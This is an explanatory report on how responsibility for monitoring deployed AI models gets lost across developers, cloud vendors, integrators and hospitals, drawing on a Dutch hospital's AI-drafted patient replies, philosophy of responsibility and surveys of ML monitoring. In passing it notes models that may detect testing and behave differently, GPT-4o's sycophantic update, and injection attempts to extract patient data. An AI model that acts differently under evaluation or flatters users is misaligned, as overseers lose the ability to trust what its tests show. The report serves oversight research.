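# Who is responsible for an AI model after launch when several organizations share it

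## What has to be done after launch, and by which organizations

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some people use these models on the website of the company that trained them. Many others use them inside another company's product, and that company may rent access to the model from a cloud service. Such a system can go wrong long after launch. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how the system behaves in real use so that someone can correct or stop it. When several organizations share the system, each can assume that another is monitoring it.

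### The organizations behind one assistant

In one example, patients send questions to a hospital through an online portal, an AI assistant drafts the replies, and doctors edit and send them. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model and can change its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output (European Union law calls this company the provider of the model). The vendor sells access to the model, here through a cloud platform. The integrator built the assistant by combining the model with instructions, patient data and record-keeping software. The hospital is the deployer, the organization that uses the system in its own work, and the doctor who opens a draft is the user. A deployment is one model in one system, used by one deployer for one purpose, so the same assistant at another hospital counts as a second deployment.

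Real hospitals have bought systems almost exactly like this one. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 doctors at a large Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. OpenAI developed the model, GPT-4. Microsoft sold access to it through its Azure cloud, and Epic, a maker of electronic health records, built it into the software where doctors read their messages. Each of four kinds of message had its own prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with the patient's question and parts of the chart. Doctors could start their reply from the draft or from a blank page, and the software did not let anyone send a draft straight to the patient. The American Medical Association's *Never terse, always on* describes the same chain of companies at Ochsner Health, a US health system. By April 2026, nearly a third of US hospitals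 had some generative AI in their health records, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026).

Each role is defined by the work it involves, so one organization can hold several. When BJC and Washington University in St. Louis adopted Epic's drafting tool, their own informatics teams worked through thousands of prompts and responses (WashU IT, 2026). They were deployers doing an integrator's work. The US telecommunications agency NTIA similarly wrote in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that a deployer that trains a model further on its own data also becomes a developer.

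In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) made a partial count of the organizations that depend on each developer. They searched the web month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for deals involving 36 model providers, and used a language model to extract the relationships reported in some 13,000 news articles, press releases and blog posts. After filtering, they had 4,520 organizations. Among the 1,204 companies with ties that concern AI models, the best-connected 10% held about 85% of the ties. Following supply relationships two steps down from each developer leads to 852 organizations for OpenAI, 924 for Anthropic and 1,019 for Google.

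These numbers count organizations and their publicly reported dealings, so they don't show how many products use each model. A search that starts from 36 model providers will also tend to find those providers at the center. But two steps is too short a distance to include the hospital in the example, which is three steps from its developer, and a hospital that never issues a press release about its software would probably not appear at all. The data do support the conclusion that a change at one developer can reach hundreds of organizations that have no direct dealings with it.

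### The work that begins at launch

Logging comes first, because most of the other tasks depend on it. For each reply, someone has to keep the patient's message, the draft, the model and prompt versions, and the text the doctor sent. Without those records, nobody can work out whether a bad reply came from the model, the prompt, the chart or the doctor.

Logs also make it possible to check quality. The Dutch researchers compared each draft with the message that went out. Doctors started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%), but in 302 of those 529, less than a tenth of the wording matched. That leaves about a quarter of all replies with a substantial share of AI text. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%, with identical prompts, a difference that a hospital tracking only the average would have missed. Even when broken down by specialty, these rates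 are a poor measure of accuracy, because doctors may accept bad drafts when they are busy or rewrite good ones because they are fussy, so someone still has to read a sample. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that nearly all drafts in live pilots needed edits before sending.

Drift is a change in the data or setting that makes a model less accurate even though the model itself has not changed. For example, drafts that were once right can become wrong after a new drug comes into use or a clinic moves. The hospital can also disrupt its own assistant by changing the record templates it reads, which *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists among the things that alter a system. Rerunning a fixed set of old test cases catches known failures that return, but it misses problems with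 kinds of cases that were rare when the set was made, so clinicians also have to review new cases.

Complaints come in even if nobody has planned for them. A patient who gets odd advice will probably tell the hospital, which cannot rewrite the model, so somebody has to sort the complaints and pass them to a company that can act. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) judges complaints alone unlikely to be sufficient for monitoring generative AI in health. A patient who receives a fluent, wrong answer may not know that it is wrong, and so may not complain.

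The assistant also needs a new round of tests whenever the model changes, but the hospital may not be told of the change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine developers disclose about the models they serve online. DeepSeek kept the model name "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. An integrator can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version, which all nine developers offer, but developers retire those versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's cloud platform listed it until September 10, 143 days later, so an integrator's deadline for switching models depended on where it had bought access. Abraham and Bucknall also found that none of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the published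 safety tests. One person did the scoring, and a co-author audited the evidence. Because the scoring relied on public documents, it would miss private disclosures to large customers.

If a check finds a problem, someone has to fix the assistant or stop it, for example by rewriting a prompt, going back to an earlier model or turning the drafts off for a week. Someone also has to report serious incidents outside the hospital, because other hospitals may have the same fault. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and CHAI, a coalition on health AI, issued guidance on these tasks in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that the guidance favors voluntary, blinded reports of AI safety events to independent organizations.

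### Why tests before launch cannot replace it

The Dutch hospital tested the assistant with some care before launch. A team of medical and technical experts revised each prompt three to six times and tried each version on at least 20 past messages. Six physicians then used the assistant in a dummy environment for three months. This testing caught errors, including a translation of "hearing loss" as "no ears". But the team left the prompts unchanged after launch, when patients' new messages could provoke faults that the past ones had not.

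*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives more general reasons. Most tests before release take place in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently afterward.

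Faults can get past the checks of a well-equipped company. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, but users minded more than expected, so it reversed the change on April 7. On March 26 it shipped an efficiency measure that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug cleared it on every later turn instead, which made the assistant forgetful. The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short.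 Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests run during the investigation showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic was the developer, vendor and integrator here, and it could read its own code and hear directly from its users. In the hospital's case, a similar complaint would have to pass from doctor to hospital to integrator to cloud platform to developer, and someone at each step would have to decide it was worth passing on.

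Evaluations have missed faults in other cases too. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, about an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too eager to agree with its users, says that the company's evaluations before release "generally looked good" and that trial users seemed to like the new version. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic review of three other bugs, in which the company's evaluations also missed what users were reporting. All of these accounts come from the companies themselves. They cover only faults that enough people noticed, so they cannot show how often testing fails.

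### An open question at NIST

The NIST report, AI 800-4, published in March 2026, collects what practitioners find difficult about monitoring. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two were by invitation, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies and the other with 26 from universities, civil society and industry. The third drew 157 people, including cloud providers, deployers and outside evaluators. In all, about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the report also draws on a review of 87 papers.

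They sorted monitoring into six categories. At the hospital, functionality monitoring checks whether the drafts are still correct, and operational monitoring checks whether they arrive on time. Human factors monitoring covers how doctors and patients interact with the assistant, including whether doctors still read drafts before sending them. Security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse, such as a message written to trick the model into revealing another patient's data. Compliance monitoring checks whether the system follows the law and the hospital's own rules. The last category, large-scale impacts, covers wider effects, such as those on patients who write in a second language.

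No single organization in the example is well placed to do all six. The report lists "Who is responsible for monitoring?" among its open questions, alongside who should remedy incidents, and one attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" This is limited evidence, because the organizers had asked people for open questions and the quotations come from notes, not recordings. Rao and colleagues did not measure how often monitoring lapses, but they record that the question of responsibility came up several times among people who work on monitoring. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's own summary, calls monitoring "a vast and fragmented space in the AI sector".

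Health care has some partial answers. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* proposes that a product's developers track drift and stability and that the organizations adopting it monitor the safety of clinical work. In the hospital example, "developers of the product" most naturally means the integrator, so the cloud platform and the company that trained the model have no stated task. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the Joint Commission's guidance tells hospitals to adopt policies that identify who monitors and evaluates their AI tools. This is sensible, but naming people in a policy does not give them the means to do the job.

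### What owning a deployment takes

Here, owning a deployment means being responsible for how it behaves. This is a working definition, not a legal one, and it is unrelated to legal title to the model's weights. An owner must have five things: information about what the system is doing, authority to change or stop it, resources (money, skilled people and time), a duty to answer for the result to somebody who can object, and a successor, because systems often stay in use after the people who look after them have left their jobs. A hospital manager who receives every complaint but cannot turn the assistant off has information but lacks authority.

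The table shows how the five might fall in the hospital example. Contracts can move almost any entry.

| Party | Information | Authority | Resources | Duty to answer | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, tests, model changes | Change or withdraw the model | Model engineers | To the vendor, by contract | None for this hospital |
| Vendor | Traffic, outages, retirement dates | Suspend access | Operations staff | To the integrator, by contract | None for this hospital |
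| Integrator | Prompts, system logs | Rewrite prompts, switch models | Product engineers | To the hospital, by contract | Depends on the contract |
| Hospital | Complaints, doctors' edits, patients' outcomes | Turn the assistant off | Clinicians, few AI engineers | To patients and regulators | Whoever inherits the post, if anyone |
| Doctor | Each draft and the patient's chart | Discard or rewrite a draft | A few minutes per message | To the patient | The colleague on the next shift |

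Suppose a model update makes the drafts leave out a drug's side effects. A careful doctor adds the missing line and moves on to the next message. In the Dutch study, the median reply took about two and a half minutes from reading to sending, leaving little time to file a report. The hospital's figures show doctors editing slightly more than last month. The integrator's logs show drafts arriving on time, the cloud platform has normal traffic, and the developer receives no report.

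## How responsibility is lost when many parties share it

Suppose one of those drafts is for a patient who has just started the drug, and the doctor sends it without adding the missing line. The patient ignores a warning sign and ends up in an emergency room. The developer, the cloud platform, the integrator, the hospital and the doctor all contributed to the harm, but none of them did anything that looked reckless at the time. Philosophers and political scientists call this the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people or organizations contributed to.

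### Blaming the top and blaming everyone

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands." He argued that so many officials contribute to each government policy that it is "difficult even in principle" to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to hold the highest-ranking official responsible or to hold the group responsible as a whole.

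Thompson objects to blaming whoever is highest in the chain of command, according to Wikisum's *Thompson*, anonymous graduate-student notes on his article. Leaders have imperfect control over the people below them, so it is wrong to blame them for everything those people do. Blaming them also achieves little. Politicians readily "accept full responsibility" because doing so cuts short the inquiry into who was at fault, and they often suffer little for it. The notes are a weak source, but Thompson himself complains in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) of people who "take responsibility" and suffer no consequences. At the hospital, the chief executive might apologize to the patient without anyone changing the prompt.

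The other answer is to blame everyone involved equally, or to blame the organization as a whole. Neither allows for degrees of blame, so an official who fought a bad policy is judged as guilty as one who pushed it through. In his later essay, Thompson adds that penalties are less likely to change behavior when they miss the people who could reasonably see themselves as responsible. He accepts fining an organization, but not as the only penalty, because individuals still have to carry out any reform.

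Thompson's alternative is to judge people one at a time. An official is responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988) explains that Thompson made the causal test weak on purpose. A person meets it if the outcome would not have happened without them, so it covers many people. Differences in knowledge, access and resources then make some of them more responsible than others. People also keep this kind of responsibility when they change jobs. Abe Beame, mayor of New York during its 1970s fiscal crisis, inherited many of the city's problems, but he had earlier been its controller and budget director, and Thompson blames him for the accounting practices of those years. *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004) notes that ranking people in this way does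 not settle what share of the compensation each should pay.

Much of the argument concerns excuses, most of them common in workplaces. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true, but if it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and nobody is responsible. "It's not my job" is a valid excuse only for someone whose job really is remote from the decision. "I didn't know" fails if the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. To be responsible, an executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were likely, not the exact mistake. A hospital's head of informatics could not have predicted that the drafts would stop mentioning side effects, but anyone in that job should know by now that models change, sometimes without notice.

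Even so, Thompson thinks that blaming individuals does not always account for all the harm. After an oil spill or a banking collapse, an investigator can give every person a fair share of blame and still find that the damage exceeds the sum of the shares. So in 2017 he proposed appointing specific people after a failure to oversee the organizational structure that produced it, and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect the job, it will be clear whom to blame for the neglect, even if many people cause the next disaster. Thompson concedes the irony of adding people to solve a problem caused by having too many. The overseers also need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know an organization best tend to depend on friends inside it.

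Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call conclusions that the difficulty is one of principle "too quick" and attribute them mainly to the method philosophers have used. In the hospital's case, they may well be right about a good part of the difficulty. An investigator with complete logs could trace much of what went wrong, so a lot of what looks like a puzzle about shared agency may just be a lack of records.

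### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, and added three more barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revised the list for machine learning. Nissenbaum starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people deserve blame for harm they caused by acting faultily. They are accountable when they come forward to answer for that harm, and each barrier gives them a reason, honest or not, to avoid doing so.

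When many people contribute to a system, the cause of a harm is hard to find. A company writes software in teams, the teams build on other people's code, the program depends on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds another layer, because a system often contains a ready-made model that many people built. Cooper and colleagues also point to a gap between design and use, where a developer builds a general model and somebody else applies it to a specific job. If the developer never said clearly what the model was for, both may share the blame. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm back through these layers as a solvable technical problem.

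Calling errors "bugs" makes the fault hard to see. Programmers have long treated some errors as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is to blame. In 1996 that was often an excuse. It is more plausible now, because a statistical model will make some mistakes even when everyone has done their work well. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is right 94% of the time. It will get about 60 of every 1,000 images wrong, and its makers can fairly say that they expected this. If accuracy slips to 90%, it will get 100 wrong. A doctor who looks at one of these errors cannot tell whether it is among the 60 that everyone accepted or the 40 that are new. Only someone who counts the errors can see the increase, so without monitoring, the makers can excuse all 100 as expected.

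People can also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet played a part but intended nothing. With machine learning, companies can instead blame chance, because training involves random steps and the same recipe can produce models that behave differently. They can also blame the user. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature. At the hospital, that user would be the doctor who pressed "send". A scheme that names one person to answer for the system could create another scapegoat.

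The last barrier is ownership without liability, where software companies claim strong property rights over their products but use license terms to disclaim responsibility for what those products do. Some suppliers of machine learning systems also refuse independent audits, citing trade secrets, which makes it harder to show that they were at fault.

This argument is conceptual, and some of its illustrations are hypothetical, so it can't show how often each barrier gets in the way. The list does fit at least one serious medical case. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies it to a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Afterward, the US Food and Drug Administration restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment. The reform changed what people had to do the next time something went wrong, but it did not decide who was to blame for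 the overdoses.

### Blame for harm and responsibility for a task

Those are two separate matters, and the word "responsible" covers both. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues distinguish five meanings of the word in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Three concern something that has already happened: having to give an account of it, deserving blame for it, and owing compensation for it. The other two concern the future: having an obligation to see to it that something happens, and having the virtue of taking on such obligations willingly and with judgment.

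The problem of many hands has been defined as a gap that arises when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome, but not any individual in it. Since "responsibility" has five meanings, the gap has five versions, and a group can have one without the others. For instance, a court might make a hospital pay compensation even though nobody deserves blame.

A lapse in monitoring is first a gap in forward-looking obligation. Suppose nobody compares the drafts with the patients' charts in March, and all of March's drafts happen to be fine. No patient is harmed, but the hospital has still gone a month without a check it needed. The gap opened on the day the assistant went live and no one took on the job. Blame comes up only if a patient gets hurt, possibly years later.

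When nobody is assigned a responsibility, there may also be nobody to blame when things go wrong. *The Food Warden*, a study of how people share out responsibilities in synthetic biology, sets out the usual philosophical link between the two. People deserve blame only if they have done something wrong, and one way to do wrong is to neglect a responsibility they already had. If nobody had the job of checking the drafts, everyone can truthfully say it wasn't their job and sincerely say they didn't know. Under Thompson's rule about negligence, some of them can still be blamed, because they should have realized that somebody needed to check. That helps assign blame for what happened to the last patient, but it doesn't give anyone the job of checking next month's drafts.

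*The Food Warden* also borrows the political theorist Robert Goodin's distinction between a duty, which prescribes an action, and a responsibility, which prescribes a result. An integrator with a duty to rerun 200 old test messages every month can do so while the drafts get worse on new kinds of messages. An integrator with a responsibility to keep the drafts accurate would have to look for those messages. Companies presumably prefer to write duties into their contracts, because duties are easier to price and to prove. But even when every duty is performed, there may still be nobody responsible for the result that the patient cares about.

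Van de Poel and colleagues discuss the principle of giving the forward-looking job to whoever is in the best position to do it. The reviewer objects that this person may have something better to do. That objection is strong in a hospital, where the doctor is the most likely to spot a missing side effect but has other patients waiting. Van de Poel and colleagues also suggest having the people concerned help work out a fair procedure for dividing the work. The reviewer doubts that people who disagree about what fairness means will agree on the procedure. In a supply chain, a more basic obstacle is that some of the parties have never heard of each other.

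Shared responsibility of this kind is already a concern in health care. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of who ensures that Swedish hospitals put clinical research into practice, warns that when a whole team is responsible for that job, no one may take responsibility for it.

### What a supply chain adds

Thompson's officials all worked for one government, and somebody above them could order an inquiry. The hospital, the integrator, the cloud platform and the developer have no common superior, so nobody can "accept full responsibility" even as a gesture. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that most work on accountability for algorithms has missed this because it looks at one organization at a time. Today's systems often combine services from several companies, each controlling its own part.

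An organization in such a chain usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but it may know nothing beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. The developer, three steps from the hospital, is probably beyond it. The hospital may well have read the developer's name in the news, but it can't see what the developer is doing to the model this month. The developer may not even know that the hospital exists.

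The horizon divides the knowledge needed for monitoring among the parties. The people who trained the model know how they tested it but not which clinics use it or for what, while the hospital knows its patients but not how the model came to behave as it does. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no organization has enough knowledge or control of both ends of the supply chain to assess the risks reliably, and that risk assessment is arguably the wrong tool for such systems. This seems too strong, because a hospital can learn a good deal about an assistant's errors by comparing drafts with charts, without knowing how the developer trained the model. But it will struggle to work out where in the chain an error came from, and so whom to call. Cobbe and colleagues make that point too, and it is better supported than their conclusion about risk assessment.

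They also describe how the sale of software has changed. A program on a disk stayed the same until the customer installed a new one. A model that runs on a provider's computers can change overnight. The provider's standard contract typically reserves the right to change, withdraw or cancel the service, and disclaims responsibility for what happens when customers use it. Most customers have to accept those terms or go without the service, because they need a large provider far more than it needs any one of them. As a result, the company that decides to change the model often isn't the one that has to notice the effects.

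The companies involved can vary from one request to the next. In one example, a service that detects a face in a video passes the image to a second company's service to identify the person, and the result may trigger an alert from a third. If no face appears, the other two companies never take part. Anyone who investigates a complaint may first have to work out which companies handled that request.

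Some measures would extend the horizon, letting organizations see more of the chain. Providers could ask customers what they intend to do with a model, much as banks have to know their customers, and engineers could track data as it passes between companies. Cobbe and colleagues expect the customer checks to reveal only a step or two of the chain. Not seeing the rest can cause problems under European data protection law. Organizations that jointly control the use of personal data have to agree on who does what, and it is not clear how they can if they don't know about each other. The paper offers no concrete remedy and doesn't measure how far a typical organization can see. These limits are reasonable for a theoretical paper, but they make the horizon a well-argued description rather than a finding about any particular industry.

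Engineers' accounts suggest that the chain also affects what people regard as their job. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers about guidelines for responsible AI. The engineers often felt that the questions in the guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they had no power to act on them. Some thought that such work belonged to the next or previous person in the chain. Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. Modularity is good engineering, and it is the reason a hospital can buy an assistant. But an engineer who has learned not to worry about how other people's modules work inside can easily stop worrying about how those modules affect patients. The interviews show that some people who build these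 systems have this attitude and can give reasons for it, but 27 interviews can't show how common it is, and people's answers to a researcher may differ from what they do at work.

### When each party expects another to act

Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for a similar effect in crowds, where each person feels less obliged to act when others could act too. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut off, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

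The numbers don't show that the victim is worse off with a crowd. If five real listeners each had a 31% chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that none of them would act would be about 16%. With a lone listener it is 15%, even though a lone listener is much more likely to act than any one member of the group. The samples were also tiny, with 13 students in each of these two conditions. So people's tendency to leave things to others is not enough to show that sharing a job makes it less likely to get done. Whether it does depends on what each of them stands to lose.

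*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which several parties would all benefit if one of them did a costly job, but each would rather somebody else did it. If the job is monitoring an AI model, each of *n* parties can check the model at a cost of *c*, and each loses *L* if nobody checks. Because *L* is larger than *c*, a party that knew it was the only one would always check.

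Now suppose that the parties decide separately, and that each one skips the check with the same probability *q*. A party that checks pays *c* for certain. A party that skips loses *L*, but only if all the others skip as well, which has probability *q*^(*n*−1). If one choice were cheaper than the other, every party would switch to it, so the situation is stable only when the two cost the same:

*c* = *L* × *q*^(*n*−1)

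Solving for *q* gives (*c*/*L*)^(1/(*n*−1)). Nobody checks when all *n* parties skip, and the probability of that is *q*^*n*, or

(*c*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

Game theorists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium. It is "mixed" because the parties choose at random and "symmetric" because they all use the same odds. The table gives the probability that nobody checks when a check costs 0.1. In the middle column, each party loses 1 if nobody checks, as might happen in a scandal that ruins them all. In the right-hand column, the parties split a total loss of 1 equally.

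| Number of parties | Each bears the full loss | They split the loss equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 5% | 29% |
| 8 | 7% | 77% |
| 10 | 8% | 100% |

With four parties, as in the hospital's chain, the system goes unchecked about 5% of the time if each would bear the full loss (middle column) and about 29% of the time if they would split it (right-hand column). The middle column never exceeds 10% for any number of parties. The right-hand column rises quickly because each new party reduces everyone's share of the loss while the cost of a check stays the same. With ten parties, each share is no larger than the cost of a check, so nobody has a reason to pay for one. Sharing is wasteful even when somebody does check, since two or three parties may pay for the same check. In both columns, the expected total cost of checks and failures is 0.4 for four parties, compared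 with 0.1 for a sole owner.

These numbers depend on three strong assumptions: the parties are identical, they can't talk to each other, and one check by any of them is enough. None of these holds in real supply chains, though the differences sometimes make responsibility less likely to be lost.

Real parties differ in what they stand to lose. If one would lose far more than a check costs and the others would lose less than that, the one will check and the others can safely rely on it. A hospital that fears for its reputation might check even if no contract required it. But much of the loss falls on patients, who aren't players in the game. Suppose patients bear 0.6 of the loss and the four organizations split the remaining 0.4 equally. Each then stands to lose 0.1, exactly the cost of a check, so none has a reason to check. A sole owner who faced the whole 0.4 would still check, but one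 who faced less than 0.1 would not. The zero in the top row of the table comes from the owner's stake in the outcome, which the title of owner does not create by itself.

The game has other stable outcomes, in which one party always checks and the rest rely on it. These leave the group better off as a whole, and real parties can talk to one another to choose who will check. One sentence in a contract between the hospital and the integrator could settle this, but it would not bind the developer, with whom the hospital has no contract. The accountability horizon makes matters worse, because parties that can't see one another have to guess who else is checking. Diekmann's players guess correctly, but real parties may not. If the hospital and the integrator each wrongly assume that the other always checks, the chance that neither does rises from 4% to 100%. Public bodies have trouble with this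 too, even when they know each other well. *Strategic Uncertainties Surrounding Mosquito-Borne Disease Policy-Making in the Netherlands* describes the control of invasive mosquitoes there as mainly a volunteer's dilemma. The players that came up most often across the study were the health ministry, the municipalities and two national agencies. The study identifies the structure of the problem but does not test Diekmann's formula, and surveys and case records would be needed to find out how often AI systems go unwatched.

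The assumption that one check is enough is the least realistic of the three. The cloud platform and the hospital can see different faults, and neither can do the other's job. When a system needs several different checks, a single lapse leaves some faults unchecked. If four organizations each do their part 90% of the time, independently, all four parts get done only about 66% of the time. An owner at the hospital could personally ensure one of those parts, but would have to rely for the other three on companies that do not work for the hospital's patients and may not know that the owner exists.

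## Evidence from machine learning systems that nobody maintained

Unmaintained systems have nobody to report on them, so researchers have had to ask people who build machine learning systems what usually happens after launch. Most of their findings concern systems simpler than frontier models, such as models that flag suspicious payments. The answers suggest that gaps in monitoring are common but provide less evidence about the cause. Two well-documented failures, one in US hospitals and one in Michigan's unemployment agency, give more detail, but neither can be explained simply by the lack of an owner.

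### How many models anyone monitors

The most specific figure comes from *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024), which reported that 38.7% of models in production were monitored. The survey ran from January to April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the figure is dated. The researchers sent the survey to their partner companies and posted it on social media. Of the 276 people who responded, 188 finished it, and most of those lived in the researchers' own countries, such as Brazil, Turkey and Germany. Practice varied a lot. The most common answer, from about a third of respondents, was that less than 20% of models were monitored, but nearly a fifth put the share at 80% or more.

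The 38.7% is an average of respondents' estimates, not a count of models. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same survey, reports that the question asked what percentage of projects in production had models "actually being monitored", based on the respondent's own experience. Each estimate counted equally, whether the respondent had worked on two projects or forty, and respondents who had left a project may not have known what happened to it.

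The paper also overstates the precision of its figures. It reports, with 95% confidence, that between 32.5% and 33.0% of respondents answered "less than 20%". The range comes from bootstrapping, which here means drawing 1,000 new samples at random from the existing answers. A range that narrow fits the uncertainty in the average of those 1,000 samples, which shrinks as more samples are drawn, however few people took the survey. For a random sample of 188 people, the usual margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, and this sample wasn't random. The survey is decent evidence that many models went unmonitored in 2022, but its percentages aren't accurate to a decimal place.

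In a newer survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) asked 91 practitioners in 11 countries whether they monitored their systems in production, and 77% said yes. The higher figure doesn't show that monitoring doubled in three years, because the two surveys asked different questions. A person who monitors one system and neglects five can truthfully answer yes in the newer survey, but would have given a low percentage in the earlier one. The samples also differ. Most of the newer respondents lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States (the paper gives the share as 78% in one place and 85% in another), and 28 of them came through a website that pays people to take surveys.

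In the newer survey, about three quarters of the people who monitored their systems had run into problems after launch, compared with fewer than half of those who did not monitor. Perhaps people start monitoring after something goes wrong. It is also likely that people who don't look for problems find fewer of them, in which case a neglected system will tend to have a clean record. Only about 20 people in the survey did not monitor their systems, so this is weak evidence at best.

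### Who looks at the alerts, and who can act on them

Even within one company, some of the work can be left to no team. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven group discussions in which 37 people who worked on machine learning systems at banks, online shops and technology companies talked through real incidents. Typically, one team checked the incoming data, another watched the model's predictions, and business analysts monitored the decisions that followed. Participants in four of the seven sessions described gaps in this coverage, which caused particular trouble where one team's part of the system met another's. When a model's output changed, the team running it sometimes traced the cause to a corrupted file or an out-of-date table that belonged to someone else. One team discovered after a few months that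 a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data.

Some teams had no formal check on whether the output was correct. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said, meaning that coworkers got in touch when something looked odd. This can work if coworkers know what to expect and report problems. It would fail at the hospital described earlier, where a busy doctor fixes the draft without reporting the problem. Another participant said that the company recorded every change to its settings, but that nobody compared those records with sudden shifts in the model's output. Nobody had the job of using the records, so this is about the closest example in this evidence to a pure case of a missing owner.

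Teams within each company could take a dispute to a shared manager, so gaps between separate companies are probably worse. Leest and colleagues didn't study that, and they relied on participants' accounts without checking them against alert settings or incident records.

An older study, Mailach and Siegmund's *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, analyzed 73 recorded talks and discussions from 2020 to 2022, mostly by people in leading positions. They attributed many of the speakers' difficulties to isolated teams, poor communication and a "leadership vacuum". But they had selected recordings in which people discussed such problems, so the study can't show how much these matter compared with technical problems. The study also deals more with putting models into use than with maintaining them.

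Two literature reviews from 2026 provide more recent evidence. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) covers 94 sources, 37 of them academic and the rest from places like software vendors' websites. Thirty of the 94 reported "organizational and skill gaps", the second most common complaint after the difficulty of finding a fault's cause. That category includes both unclear responsibilities and lack of expertise, so the number of sources that found a missing owner may be lower than 30. Ten sources offered some remedy, mainly simpler dashboards and better documentation. These help inexperienced people interpret monitoring data but don't establish who is responsible for checking it.

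Even when somebody is responsible for monitoring a model, they may stop paying attention to its alerts. A monitor usually raises an alert when a measurement crosses a threshold. If the threshold is too sensitive, a public holiday or a sales campaign will set it off, and after enough false alarms engineers start to assume the next one is false too. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, concludes that repeated alerts lead some teams to ignore their monitoring or switch it off. It cites only one study for this, so it is unclear how common the problem is. The choice of the 44 studies was also somewhat subjective. When two of the reviewers separately judged which full papers to include, their agreement scored 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled the differences by discussion.

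Better thresholds would reduce false alarms. One team in the discussions led by Leest and colleagues avoided many of them by treating a change as serious only when several measurements shifted together. Someone still has to choose which measurements to combine and revisit that choice when the system changes.

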